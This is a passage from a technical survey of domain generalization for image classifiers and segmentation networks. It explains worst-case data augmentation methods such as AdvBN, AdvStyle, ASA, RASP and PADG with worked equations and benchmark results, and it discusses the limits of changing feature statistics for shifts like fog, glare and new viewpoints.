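With a gradient of norm 2 and $\gamma=10$, the features move by 0.2. The loss itself rises by about 0.4, the price takes back 0.2, and the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by 0.2. (The main text of the 2018 paper prints $1/\gamma$ in place of $1/2\gamma$, but the proof in its appendix yields the factor of one half.)

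A more exact version includes the curvature of the loss. For a single feature with curvature $h$, the move is $G/(\gamma-h)$. In the example, setting $h=5$ doubles the move to 0.4, and the move grows without limit as $\gamma$ falls towards 5. The theory therefore requires $\gamma$ to exceed the largest curvature. It also assumes that some image exists for every possible list of features, which is false for the many networks whose last hidden layer never outputs negative numbers.

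The formula explains why the method reaches only domains close to the source. A high price allows only small moves, while a price below the curvature removes the mathematical basis for expecting the image to stay near its original content. In addition, the gradient nearly vanishes for images that the network already classifies confidently. With cross-entropy and two classes it is

$$G=(1-p_y)\,(w_{\text{other}}-w_y),$$

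where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true class and the $w$ are the final layer's weights for each class. An image with $p_y=0.99$ moves only a fiftieth as far as one with $p_y=0.5$. Late in training, when the network is confident about most source images, one step of the theory hardly changes them.

### Results on digits and synthetic roads

For the digit experiment, Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 images from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in white on black. They tested it on four other collections: house numbers photographed in the street (SVHN), MNIST digits over colour backgrounds (MNIST-M), computer-generated digits (SYN) and handwritten postal codes (USPS). With four rounds and $\gamma=1$, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 33.5% on SVHN, from 54.8% to 58.4% on MNIST-M and from 40.6% to 44.1% on SYN. It fell from 78.9% to 76.8% on USPS, which closely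 resembles MNIST, so preparing for distant domains slightly reduced accuracy on a near one.

The choice of $\gamma$ made surprisingly little difference. After two rounds, accuracy on SVHN stayed between 29.9% and 32.7% for every value from one millionth to ten thousand. This is convenient, since nobody can tune $\gamma$ without images from the target. But if the penalty controlled how far the search goes, as the theory describes, changing $\gamma$ this much should matter a great deal. Something else, probably the fixed number of ascent steps, seems to limit the search.

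Volpi and colleagues also compared their method with ADDA, a domain adaptation method that uses images from the target domain. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but worse on SYN.

The road experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated driving scenes that shows similar streets at dawn, in fog, at night, in spring and in winter. Each training set had 900 small images from one place in one condition, and the test sets came from two other places in all five conditions. The method ran for one round. It improved the networks trained on highway scenes in all 50 combinations of training condition and test set. The largest gain was for training at night, where the average over ten test sets rose from 13.1 to 21.8 mIoU. The ordinary network trained on night images had evidently become too specialised to dark scenes, and adding the changed copies reduced this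 specialisation.

The gains did not hold for every source, however. When the training images showed a city resembling New York in spring, the method did worse than ERM on nine of ten test sets, and its average fell from 20.2 to 17.9. Even the successful networks scored too low for practical use, so the experiment is evidence only of the direction of the effect.

### Reaching further from the source

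Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, saw a conflict in the original objective. The generated images should differ greatly from the source, but the feature penalty holds them close to it. Their method, M-ADA, adds a reward for looking unfamiliar. They first train an auto-encoder $V$, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on the source images alone. It rebuilds source images well and unfamiliar images badly. The search then maximises

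$$L(\theta,x,y_0)-\alpha\,c_\theta+\beta\,\|x-V(x)\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the price of moving in features and $\beta$ the reward for moving away from the source in pixels. The reward raised the Wasserstein distance between source and generated images from 0.032 to 0.078.

M-ADA also changes how the network learns from the generated images. At each step it makes a trial update on the source, measures the loss of the updated weights on every generated domain, then adjusts the original weights to lower both the source loss and these losses. This trains a single network to do well on domains that the trial update did not use. Volpi and colleagues instead trained several networks with different values of $\gamma$ and used the most confident one's prediction for each image. In the comparison by Qiao and colleagues, that ensemble had seven times as many parameters as M-ADA but was less accurate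 on the digits (55.8% against 59.5%).

When parts were removed one at a time, accuracy on the digits fell by about four points, to 55.4%, without the auto-encoder's reward for distance, and to 58.6% without the trial updates. Unexpectedly, it fell by less than one point, to 58.7%, without the feature penalty, on which the whole theory rests. Accuracy peaked at three generated domains and declined with more, and a very large $\beta$ also lowered it somewhat. On small photographs with the most severe level of artificial corruption, M-ADA scored 65.6%, against 58.3% for the original method and 56.1% for ERM. On SYNTHIA it gained only 0.5 to 2.7 points over the original method.

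*AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) searches over standard image operations instead of individual pixel values. It combines up to three of twelve operations, such as rotating an image or shifting it sideways, and uses gradient ascent to set the strength of each. The ascent increases the loss, again minus a penalty for distance in feature space. Changing a few parameters can rotate a whole image or alter its colours throughout, which pixel-by-pixel ascent almost never does. In a plot of the features, images from the original method lay close to MNIST, while those from AdvST spread over much of the area occupied by the four target datasets.

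Zheng and colleagues report these accuracies for training on 10,000 MNIST images. RandAug applies image operations chosen at random, without any search for harmful ones:

| Method | USPS | MNIST-M | SYN | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.9 | 52.7 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 49.3 |
| Volpi and colleagues | 77.3 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 35.5 | 54.6 |
| M-ADA | 78.5 | 67.9 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 59.5 |
| RandAug | 77.3 | 74.0 | 59.6 | 54.8 | 66.4 |
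| AdvST | 94.8 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 67.5 | 80.1 |

RandAug beats both pixel-based searches by a wide margin, so the kind of change matters more here than whether a search selects it. AdvST outperforms RandAug, but it uses a different set of operations and adds further loss terms, so its lead does not isolate the effect of searching. In a closer comparison within the same framework, adding the adjustable operations alone raised accuracy from 59.3% to 77.0%, but this gain still combines the effects of the operations and the search.

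AdvST's advantage shrinks on harder data. When trained on photographs from PACS, AdvST averaged 64.1% on paintings, cartoons and sketches, against 44.6% for RandAug and 37.8% for the original method. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, the three scored 27.1%, 26.3% and 24.3%. The search is also limited to images that the chosen operations can produce.

### What the guarantee covers

The penalty form does provide a genuine guarantee. By the definition of the supremum, every distribution $P$ satisfies

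$$\mathbb{E}_P[L]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\,D_\theta(P,P_0).$$

Suppose the average surrogate loss is 0.5 and $\gamma=10$. For a target distribution at distance 0.02, the average loss is at most 0.7. That distance is the transport cost, before multiplying by $\gamma$, of moving every image by 0.2. For a target at distance 1, the bound is 10.5, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

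The inequality holds only if $\phi_\gamma$ is the true maximum. If gradient ascent does not find it, the computed surrogate is too low, and the real loss may exceed the bound computed from it. The inequality also requires an average over the whole source distribution, but training has only a sample from it.

Even with a perfect search, nobody can know the necessary $\rho$ without images from the target. The guarantee also covers only changes in appearance that leave label frequencies exactly the same, because changing a label has infinite cost, and few real domains meet that condition. If 10% of slides at the source hospital show a tumour and 11% do at the target, any plan that turns one distribution into the other must turn some healthy slides into tumour slides, so the distance is infinite however similar the slides look.

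### Average, worst case or quantile

With several source domains, training can use the differences between them to judge which shifts are likely. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat domains as draws from a population, such as all hospitals that might use a classifier. Each model then has a spread of losses across the population, and training can minimise the average loss, the worst loss or a quantile. The $\alpha$-quantile is the smallest value that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the domains do not exceed. An invented example with ten hospitals shows how the choice matters:

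| Model | Loss at the ten hospitals | Average | 0.9-quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 at eight, 1.5 at two | 0.38 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4 at nine, 2.0 at one | 0.56 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.7 at all ten | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Model A performs best on average but fails at two hospitals. Model C has the best worst-case performance, but improving the result at one hospital makes it less accurate at the other nine. Model B ranks first by the quantile, despite failing badly at one hospital. Which model is preferable depends on whether that hospital can detect the failure and do without the classifier.

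Eastwood and colleagues point out that minimising the worst loss over all possible domains is impossible without restricting how the domains may differ. Volpi and colleagues impose such a restriction through the distance $\rho$. Quantile risk minimisation instead uses the source domains to estimate how much domains differ. At each step it computes the loss on every source domain, fits a smooth distribution to these losses, and lowers that distribution's $\alpha$-quantile. The smoothed distribution can extend beyond the largest loss seen in training, so the method allows for target domains harder than any source.

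They tested it on iWildCam, which contains photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras, 243 for training and 48 others for testing. ERM had an average loss of 1.31, a 0.9-quantile of 2.73 and a worst-camera loss of 5.25. Training for the 0.9-quantile lowered all three, to 0.98, 1.81 and 4.48. GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst training domains, did worse than ERM on all three, so guarding against the hardest training cameras evidently did not prepare it for the hardest new ones. The choice of $\alpha$ matters, though, since training for the 0.25-quantile raised the average loss to 2.03.

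The formal result for quantiles also needs many domains. The estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of domains and the number of images in each grow, provided that future domains come from the same population. Four domains, as in PACS, provide little information about the worst tenth of a population, and variation across domains can't be estimated from a single source domain. Across five benchmarks with four or six domains each, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy, slightly above ERM at 63.3%.

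Without an assumption that ties future domains to past ones, a bound has to include the distance between them. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, a preprint by a different Zheng from the one behind AdvST, has a recent example. If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, the average loss on the targets exceeds that on the sources by at most

$$2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d,$$

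where $\bar d$ is the average distance between a source and a target, defined as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that stays finite. (The full bound has another term, for the limited number of training images, whose derivation looks doubtful. The distance term follows from a standard inequality.)

The distance $\bar d$ ranges from 0, for identical domains, to about 0.83, for domains with no images in common. Above 0.35, the permitted rise is larger than $M$, the highest possible loss, so the bound excludes nothing. Daytime and night-time photographs practically never coincide, so their distance is far above 0.35. As Zheng acknowledges, training cannot reduce the term because it depends on the domains, not the network. A particular network may still do well at night, but only a test on night-time images can establish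 that.

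## Searching for the most damaging feature statistics

Volpi and colleagues searched for damaging images by changing pixels, but most of the changed images stayed close to the source. Between 2020 and 2023, four methods searched over channel means and standard deviations instead. A 768 by 768 colour image has about 1.8 million pixel values but only six of these statistics, a mean and a standard deviation for each colour channel. Changing them can darken or tint a whole street without moving the kerbs and lamp posts, so the labels usually still fit.

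In outline, each method solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{(\mu',\sigma')\in\,\mathcal{U}} L\Big(\theta,\;\sigma'\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu',\;y\Big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a feature map or the image itself, and $L$ is the loss that the remaining layers compute from the changed $x$. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the statistics the search may choose from. The methods differ in whose statistics they change, how they search, and what limits the search.

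### Multiplying the statistics of a batch

Adversarial Batch Normalization (AdvBN) comes from Wu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*. It starts from a network that already works, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and splits it after the first of its four groups of blocks. A batch of images passes through the early part and gives a feature map $f$, in which each channel has a mean $\mu(f)$ over the whole batch. AdvBN changes the map to

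$$f'=\delta_\sigma\,\big(f-\mu(f)\big)+\delta_\mu\,\mu(f).$$

Each channel has its own two multipliers, $\delta_\sigma$ for the spread and $\delta_\mu$ for the mean, and all images in the batch share them. At 1 they leave the map unchanged. The search repeats the step familiar from pixel-level adversarial training, with multipliers in place of pixels:

$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\tau\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

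Multiplying makes the permitted change proportional to the channel's mean, so one bound $\epsilon$ works for channels with very different values. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so its length stays the same even when the network is already confident. In theory, the pixel search of Volpi and colleagues makes almost no progress in that case.

Suppose that a network scores an image by the mean of one channel minus the mean of another, and that a positive score gives the right answer. With means of 5 and 2, the score is 3. The loss rises as the score falls, so the search lowers the multiplier of the channel with mean 5 and raises the other. With $\tau=0.2$, three steps give

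$$5(0.8)-2(1.2)=1.6,\qquad 5(0.6)-2(1.4)=0.2,\qquad 5(0.4)-2(1.6)=-1.2.$$

The answer becomes wrong at the third step. If $\epsilon=0.5$, the multipliers stop at 0.5 and 1.5, and the score stops at −0.5.

The network then trains on the sum of two losses, one for the original features and one for the changed features. Training updates only the layers after the split. Their batch normalisation layers keep a separate set of averages for the changed features, so that those features do not distort the averages used for ordinary images. On ImageNet this fine-tuning takes 20 epochs.

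### Changing six numbers in one step

AdvStyle works on the image before it enters the network. Zhong and colleagues treat the six colour statistics of each training image as numbers to learn. These start at their true values and take a single step up the gradient of the segmentation loss:

$$\mu^{+}=\mu+\gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu},\qquad \sigma^{+}=\sigma+\gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma},\qquad \gamma=3.$$

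Several steps gave similar results but took more computation. The network then trains on the original and restyled images with equal weight. The search gives the same image a different style the next time it comes up because the network has changed.

The step is proportional to the gradient, so its length varies. The red mean moves by 0.3 if the loss rises by 0.1 per unit of that mean, compared with 0.03 if the loss rises by 0.01. The published algorithm does not project the result back into an allowed set, so only the learning rate $\gamma$ and the use of a single step limit how far the statistics move. The right $\gamma$ also depends on the network. Zhong and colleagues had to set it to 20,000 for a small digit classifier without batch normalisation, because its gradients were tiny.

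### Learning how widely to vary each channel

Adversarial Style Augmentation (ASA), by Zhang and colleagues, samples new feature statistics as DSU does, from Gaussians centred on the original ones. DSU estimates the widths of these Gaussians from the batch, whereas ASA makes them parameters and trains them to increase the loss. The module that implements ASA is called AdvStyle, but it is a separate method from that of Zhong and colleagues.

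A gradient reversal layer lets one pass through the network adjust the width to raise the loss and the ordinary weights to lower it, in the same update. The layer leaves the width unchanged on the way forward and multiplies its gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, with $\lambda=5$ by default. For example, if the width is 0.5 and the draw is 2, a channel's mean moves from 5 to $5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$. If the loss at that point rises by 0.1 per unit of the mean, its derivative with respect to the width is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, which the layer turns into −1. An optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 subtracts 0.001 times this gradient, so the width grows to 0.501.

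A standard identity for Gaussians gives the average direction of this search. Let a single statistic have the value $\mu$, the width $\Sigma$ and a random draw $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian. If the loss depends on it through a smooth function $\ell$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\Sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mu+\epsilon\Sigma)\big]=\Sigma\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell''(\mu+\epsilon\Sigma)\big].$$

The width therefore grows where the loss curves upwards, because moving one way raises the loss more than moving the other way lowers it. Where the loss is linear, the two effects cancel and the width stays the same on average, whereas AdvBN would immediately move the statistics in the direction that raises the loss. ASA thus searches for the worst case in a weaker sense. It chooses a harmful spread of styles, and training uses random draws from that spread, most of them close to the original. The objective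 does not explicitly bound the widths or include a separate term for unchanged images.

### Pushing an image towards a wrong class

AdvBN, AdvStyle and ASA change feature statistics in whichever direction raises the loss on the true label. *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (Kim and Han, 2023) introduces RASP, which instead picks a wrong class at random for each image and changes the statistics to make the network more likely to predict that class. A photograph of a dog might be pushed towards "horse" on one occasion and "guitar" on another. Kim and Han expect this to produce more realistic features than only making the true class less likely.

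With the wrong class $y_{\text{target}}$ as the label in the loss, each step is

$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t-\epsilon\,\|\mu_0\|_2\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\mu_t}L(y_{\text{target}})\big),$$

and the standard deviations move in the same way. Here $\|\mu_0\|_2$ is the length of the list of original channel means, so layers with larger values get larger steps. The search runs for at most five steps and ends once the probability of the true class falls below 0.8. An image on which the network is already less certain than that keeps its statistics. RASP may act before the second, third and fourth residual blocks, each time with probability one half.

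Such changes can distort the features so much that the network learns less from the source images. To limit the damage, Kim and Han send each batch along two paths with the same weights, one with the changes and one without. After a block, again with probability one half, they normalise the features of both paths, mix them, and give the mixture the statistics of the changed path:

$$z_{\text{out}}=\sigma_{\text{adv}}\big(\alpha\,\tilde z_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde z_{\text{adv}}\big)+\mu_{\text{adv}},\qquad \alpha\sim\mathrm{Beta}(0.1,0.1).$$

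With this distribution, $\alpha$ is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 about 80% of the time, so the mixture usually takes almost all of its spatial pattern from one path. The mixture always has the harmful style.

### How far the statistics move

The best AdvBN setting on ImageNet was six steps of 0.2 with $\epsilon=1.1$, which allows every multiplier to range from −0.1 to 2.1. This range permits large perturbations. A channel's mean can double or vanish, and a negative multiplier on the spread inverts the channel's pattern. For example, if a channel has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 and its mean stays at 5, a spread multiplier of −0.1 changes the values to 5.3, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.7. The position with the strongest response now has the weakest, and a tenth of the contrast is left.

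A multiplier becomes negative only if all six steps point downwards, since five steps down and one up leave it at 0.2. (The range follows from the algorithm and settings printed in the paper, and the released code may handle the clipping differently.)

Wu and colleagues set the bound to 0.2 times the number of steps, minus 0.1. This trims only half of the final step, so in practice the number of steps determines the strength of the search. As they added steps, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell, while results on the shifted test sets improved up to a point and then worsened. Ordinary accuracy alone would have favoured a weaker search, so the choice of six steps must have drawn on shifted test images, which are not available for an unseen domain.

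When Wu and colleagues turned perturbed features back into images, using the kind of decoder that Huang and Belongie used, the colours were unnatural, a dog's fur was smoothed and a zebra had no stripes. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 45.8% of images decoded without perturbation, but only 1.6% of the perturbed ones. Fine-tuning with AdvBN raised accuracy on the perturbed images to only 4.7%. The method evidently helps with milder shifts but does not make the network resistant to the styles that its search can produce.

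RASP moves the statistics less in a typical channel. In a layer with 64 channels of equal mean, one step with the default $\epsilon$ of 2/255 changes each mean by about 6%, and five steps change it by about 31%. But every channel gets the same absolute step, so a much smaller mean can change by several times its original value. As in AdvBN, nothing in the update stops a small standard deviation from turning negative.

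The stopping rule and the number of steps affect the balance between accuracy on target domains near the training data and accuracy on distant ones. Kim and Han tested this on Office-Home, which has photographs, product pictures, art and clip art in 65 classes. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0, which in effect removes the stopping rule, raised accuracy on clip art from 57.6% to 58.0% but lowered it on product pictures from 75.2% to 72.4%, and lowered the average from 67.3% to 65.7%. Extending the search from one step to five raised accuracy on clip art from 53.0% to 57.6% and hardly changed it on photographs.

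Three steps gave both the best average over targets and the best accuracy on held-out source images. The number of steps could therefore have been chosen using source images, unlike with AdvBN, though neighbouring settings differ by only a few tenths of a point.

AdvStyle and ASA were less sensitive. AdvStyle worked best with $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and still helped at 0.1, but a value of 40 harmed training, probably because the styles became unrealistic. ASA beat DSU for every $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 20.

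### Gains over ordinary training

All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s. The tests differ in difficulty and number of source domains, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Test | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBN | ImageNet-C, weighted error (lower is better) | 76.7 | 72.7 |
| AdvBN | ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| AdvStyle | GTAV to three collections of real streets, mIoU | 27.4 | 37.4 |
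| ASA | One PACS domain to the other three, accuracy | 50.5 | 67.1 |
| RASP | DomainNet, one of six domains held out, accuracy | 44.0 | 47.2 |

The Sketch result for AdvBN depends on a choice that a user could not make in a new domain. The later layers end up with two sets of normalisation averages, and one must be chosen at test time. Wu and colleagues used the ordinary set where a standard network still did well and the auxiliary set where it did badly, but measuring the standard network's accuracy requires labelled test images. With the ordinary set, Sketch accuracy is 26.4%.

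Pixel-level adversarial training, also run as fine-tuning, reached 73.7 on ImageNet-C and 25.3% on Sketch. Changing feature statistics therefore did better than changing pixels, but only by about one point on each test. On photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, the two methods scored about the same (9.0% and 9.1%), though AdvBN reached 11.9% when it used its auxiliary averages.

The benefit of AdvBN varied across the 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, each of which has five strengths. The weighted error fell by five or six points for the three kinds of noise, by three for fog and not at all for zoom blur. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned with AdvBN a network already trained with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each image. The overall error fell from 68.4 to 64.6. At the highest strength, the error rate fell from 94% to 84% on Gaussian noise but rose from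 71% to 80% on motion blur.

The experiments on SYNTHIA's synthetic street scenes used the milder setting of three steps and $\epsilon=0.5$. After training on a New York-like city in spring, the average over ten combinations of place and condition rose from 35.9 to 41.7 mIoU. On the highway at night, the score rose from 16.9 to 25.9. Training on the highway at dawn brought a smaller rise, from 41.7 to 44.8.

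AdvBN improved all 20 scores, including those from the New York source, where the pixel search of Volpi and colleagues had done worse than ERM. Longer training may explain some of the improvement, because AdvBN added 30 epochs to a baseline of 80. Pixel-level adversarial training is a fairer comparison, since it had the same schedule as AdvBN and a tuned bound. It averaged 38.8 and 43.1, roughly two to three points below AdvBN.

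AdvStyle has a larger advantage over pixel changes. Zhong and colleagues ran their own version of Volpi and colleagues' method on GTAV, and with its best learning rate it averaged 34.0 mIoU, against 37.4 for AdvStyle. Segmentation labels every pixel, so a change that leaves the whole image recognisable can still make individual pixels look like another class. Changing only the six statistics largely avoids this. The two kinds of search also complement each other, since choosing one at random for each training step gave 38.2 mIoU.

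The gain on GTAV probably comes from the network learning to rely less on colour and contrast, since AdvStyle makes the game look only slightly more like real streets. Zhong and colleagues compared histograms of pixel values and found that AdvStyle lowered the average KL divergence from the real collections from 0.417 to 0.395. The larger ResNet-101 gained less from AdvStyle than ResNet-50 did. Its average rose from 31.5 to 37.3, which is no better than ResNet-50 with the same method.

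ASA gains more from learning which channels to vary than from learning how much to vary them overall. Zhang and colleagues separated the direction of the widths (their relative sizes across channels) from their overall size. On PACS with a single source, DSU scored 57.3%. Learning only the overall size raised this to 61.6%, only the direction to 64.9%, and both to 67.1%. This fits DSU's weakness of assigning small widths to any statistic that hardly varies within the source.

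The improvement was greatest for networks trained on sketches, whose accuracy on the other three domains rose from 31.4% to 61.8%. Sketches have little colour and few textures, so these statistics hardly vary during ordinary training.

Even so, the network's features for different domains remain easy to tell apart with ASA. Zhang and colleagues measured the A-distance between the features of art images (the source domain) and sketches (the target domain). This distance is usually defined to be 0 when a classifier can only guess which domain an image comes from and 2 when it is always right. ASA lowered it from 1.99 to 1.78, at which a classifier still identifies the domain about 94% of the time.

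RASP slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs but produces larger gains in other domains. On DomainNet with a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 48.5% on sketches and from 45.3% to 50.2% on paintings, but fell from 57.9% to 56.8% on photographs. On PACS, accuracy on photographs fell from 95.6% to 94.1%, while average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 84.7%.

RASP's distinctive components contribute only modestly to that average. It is still 84.1% when RASP lowers the score of the true class instead of targeting a random wrong one. Without feature mixing it is 83.7%, with most of the drop on art and photographs.

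### Where in the network to search

Pan and colleagues found that feature statistics describe appearance in early layers and mostly content in deep ones, which suggests that a search in deep layers should do harm. Zhong and colleagues tested this by applying AdvStyle at different depths of a ResNet-50. The average mIoU was 37.4 when they applied it to the input image, and 34.8, 31.2, 27.4 and 26.9 when they applied it after each successive group of blocks. The network scored 27.4 without AdvStyle, so there was no benefit by the third group. However, a single learning rate may not suit every layer, which could exaggerate the decline.

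AdvBN also did worst in the deepest position tested, after the third group of blocks. Wu and colleagues combined all their positions with AutoAugment, a fixed collection of image alterations, so the proper reference is a network fine-tuned with AutoAugment alone:

| Position of AdvBN | ImageNet-C error | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (AutoAugment only) | 72.1 | 26.7 |
| After the first group | 68.6 | 30.3 |
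| After the second group | 70.0 | 33.2 |
| After the third group | 75.0 | 26.1 |

Placing AdvBN after the third group made both results worse than using AutoAugment alone. This could be because the deep statistics carry content or, as Wu and colleagues note, because fewer layers were left to train. The best position was after the first group for corruptions and after the second for sketches, perhaps because the second group's statistics describe larger textures that a sketch lacks.

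Classification across drawings and photographs seems to need changes in several layers. On PACS, RASP reached 81.4% accuracy when it acted on colours alone, 83.0% when it acted before either the second or the third block, 80.5% before the fourth, and 84.7% before all three blocks. ASA reached 56.6% with one position, 66.3% with four and 67.1% with all six.

Kim and Han also tested the image-level AdvStyle, which they call ASA, on PACS. It scored 78.8%, only half a point above ERM. Zhong and colleagues report a much larger gain on PACS, from 58.9% to 65.4%, when training on one domain at a time. With three source domains, the training images already vary in colour, which may leave less for AdvStyle to add.

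AdvStyle applies one change to the whole image, whereas real conditions vary across a scene. To address this, Zhong and colleagues gave each quarter of the image its own six numbers. The average rose only from 37.4 to 37.8, and the score on Cityscapes did not improve.

### Worst-case styles for vision-language models

More recent work applies the search to models that connect images with text. CLIP, the best-known, learned from a vast collection of captioned images to give an image and its description similar features. It can classify an image by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". In prompt tuning, developers keep CLIP's weights fixed and train a few extra vectors, called prompts, which enter the network with the text or the image.

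*Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents PADG, which adds a search for harmful statistics to this kind of training. PADG first uses the language model GPT-3 to describe how each class looks in each domain and to condense the answers into a description that holds across domains. This description then guides the learning of a text prompt for each class. In a later stage, the search restyles every training image so that its features match the text of its class as poorly as possible.

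PADG builds the new statistics from those of other images in the batch. At the output of the image encoder's first layer,

$$\hat\mu_i=\alpha_{i,0}\,\mu(x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\alpha_{i,j}\,\mu(x_j),$$

with the same weights for the standard deviations. Cheng and colleagues call the weights $\alpha$ stylisation prompts, though they contain no words. If an image has a channel mean of 5, two others have 3 and 9, and the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the new mean is 7. The search takes sign steps on the weights to maximise

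$$L(\hat z,y)-\gamma\,\|\hat z-z\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ and $\hat z$ are the final features of the original and the restyled image, and rescales the weights after each step. The second term is the feature-distance penalty of Volpi and colleagues, so a style may be harmful only as long as the features stay fairly close to the original. The image prompts then train on a weighted sum of the losses for the original and the restyled image. A further term keeps the features near those of the unmodified CLIP.

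PADG cannot produce some of the styles that AdvBN can. As long as the weights are positive and sum to one, the new mean in the example cannot exceed 9, so PADG, like MixStyle, is limited to the range of styles in the batch. In return, every new style is a blend of real ones. Cheng and colleagues report that PADG outperforms earlier methods on five benchmarks, but the complete system also relies on the text descriptions and on stored features of each source domain at test time, so these results don't show how much the search contributes.

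### The cost of training

The search runs only in training, so AdvBN, AdvStyle, ASA and RASP do not slow the finished network. Each search step needs a forward and a backward pass through the layers after the perturbation. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with the standard AdvBN setting took Wu and colleagues 48 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. The time grew from 30 hours with three search steps to 59 with eight, or about six hours per step. By extrapolation, fine-tuning with no search steps would take around 13 hours, so the search accounted for nearly three quarters of the 48 hours. Moving AdvBN deeper into the network shortens the passes. Fine-tuning took only 15 hours with AdvBN after the third group of blocks, but AdvBN did not help at that position.

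According to Zhong and colleagues, AdvStyle almost doubles the computation needed for training because each batch needs an additional forward and backward pass. RASP can need more, since with three positions, each used with probability one half, and up to five steps at each, it makes up to 7.5 partial passes per batch on average, in addition to running the second path.

ASA needs the least computation of these methods. It uses gradient reversal to train the widths and the network in the same pass, and adds only two parameters per channel at each position. Zhang and colleagues also tried separate, alternating updates, as in the other methods. With a single source domain, alternating updates reached 68.1% on PACS, compared with 67.1% for gradient reversal. With three source domains, both versions reached 87.0%.

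## Shifts that feature statistics miss, and changes that alter the label

Style augmentation relies on the assumption that a channel's mean and standard deviation describe only the look of an image. But changing these statistics cannot imitate some natural shifts, and it can also remove what the label describes, so that the model trains on a wrong label.

### Fog and distance

In the usual physical model of fog, light from an object fades exponentially with distance, and scattered light replaces it. If a point at distance $d$ has brightness $J$ in clear air, its brightness in fog is

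$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big),$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself and $\beta$ its density. At $\beta=0.03$ per metre, the share of light that gets through is 0.55 from an object 20 m away and 0.05 from one 100 m away.

Suppose a dark car has brightness 60, a pale wall 140 and the fog 200, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column of the table shows the closest least-squares match that a single change of mean and standard deviation can reach if the four patches are equally large.

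| Patch | Clear air | Fog | Best single style change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 m | 60 | 123 | 158 |
| Wall at 20 m | 140 | 167 | 182 |
| Car at 100 m | 60 | 193 | 158 |
| Wall at 100 m | 140 | 197 | 182 |

Fog reduces the difference between car and wall from 80 to 44 at the near distance and to 4 at the far one. The style change scales both differences by the same factor, to 24, so nearby objects come out fainter than they would in fog and distant ones clearer.

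Changing the statistics inside the network can have a less uniform effect across positions, because most networks set negative values to zero between layers. If a channel has the values −3 and 1 at two positions, adding 2 gives −1 and 3. After negative values are set to zero, the first position is 0 with or without the addition, while the second rises from 1 to 3. But which positions are affected depends on what the channel responds to, so the effect would vary with distance only if the channel happened to respond to distance.

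Deeper layers also combine information from a larger area, so a network may recognise a faint car partly from the road beneath it. But they cannot restore detail the camera never recorded. At 200 m, the difference between car and wall is 0.2 of a brightness level, and a camera that stores whole levels will usually give both the same value. The network can then only guess from the surroundings.

### Local changes, new viewpoints and unfamiliar objects

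Glare from low sun can brighten only part of an image. If it raises a tenth of the pixels to 255 while the others still average 100, the mean rises to 115.5. Adding 15.5 to every pixel produces the same mean, but it brightens the whole street slightly instead of creating a patch of glare. Other local changes include a drop on the lens, which bends and blurs the light behind it, and a parked van, which may hide half of a cyclist. Training can imitate such changes by altering parts of images, but not by altering the statistics of whole channels.

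A new viewpoint may not change the statistics, because the mean and standard deviation do not depend on position. Turning a photograph upside down moves nearly every pixel but leaves the mean and standard deviation of all three colour channels unchanged. Unfamiliar objects are a separate problem. Restyling images of streets adds no new objects to them, and a network with 19 classes has to give an overturned trailer one of those 19 labels.

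This limit affects PADG, the method that adds a search for harmful styles to CLIP. Cheng and colleagues included the search partly because text describes changes of viewpoint and background poorly. But the search only reweights means and deviations, so it cannot produce either change.

Even when datasets differ in colour, their channel means only partly distinguish them. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reduced each image from three large collections to its average colour and trained a classifier to name the collection. The classifier was right 48.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It easily recognised one collection, YFCC, because its images are much darker, but often confused the other two.

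### Class information in the statistics

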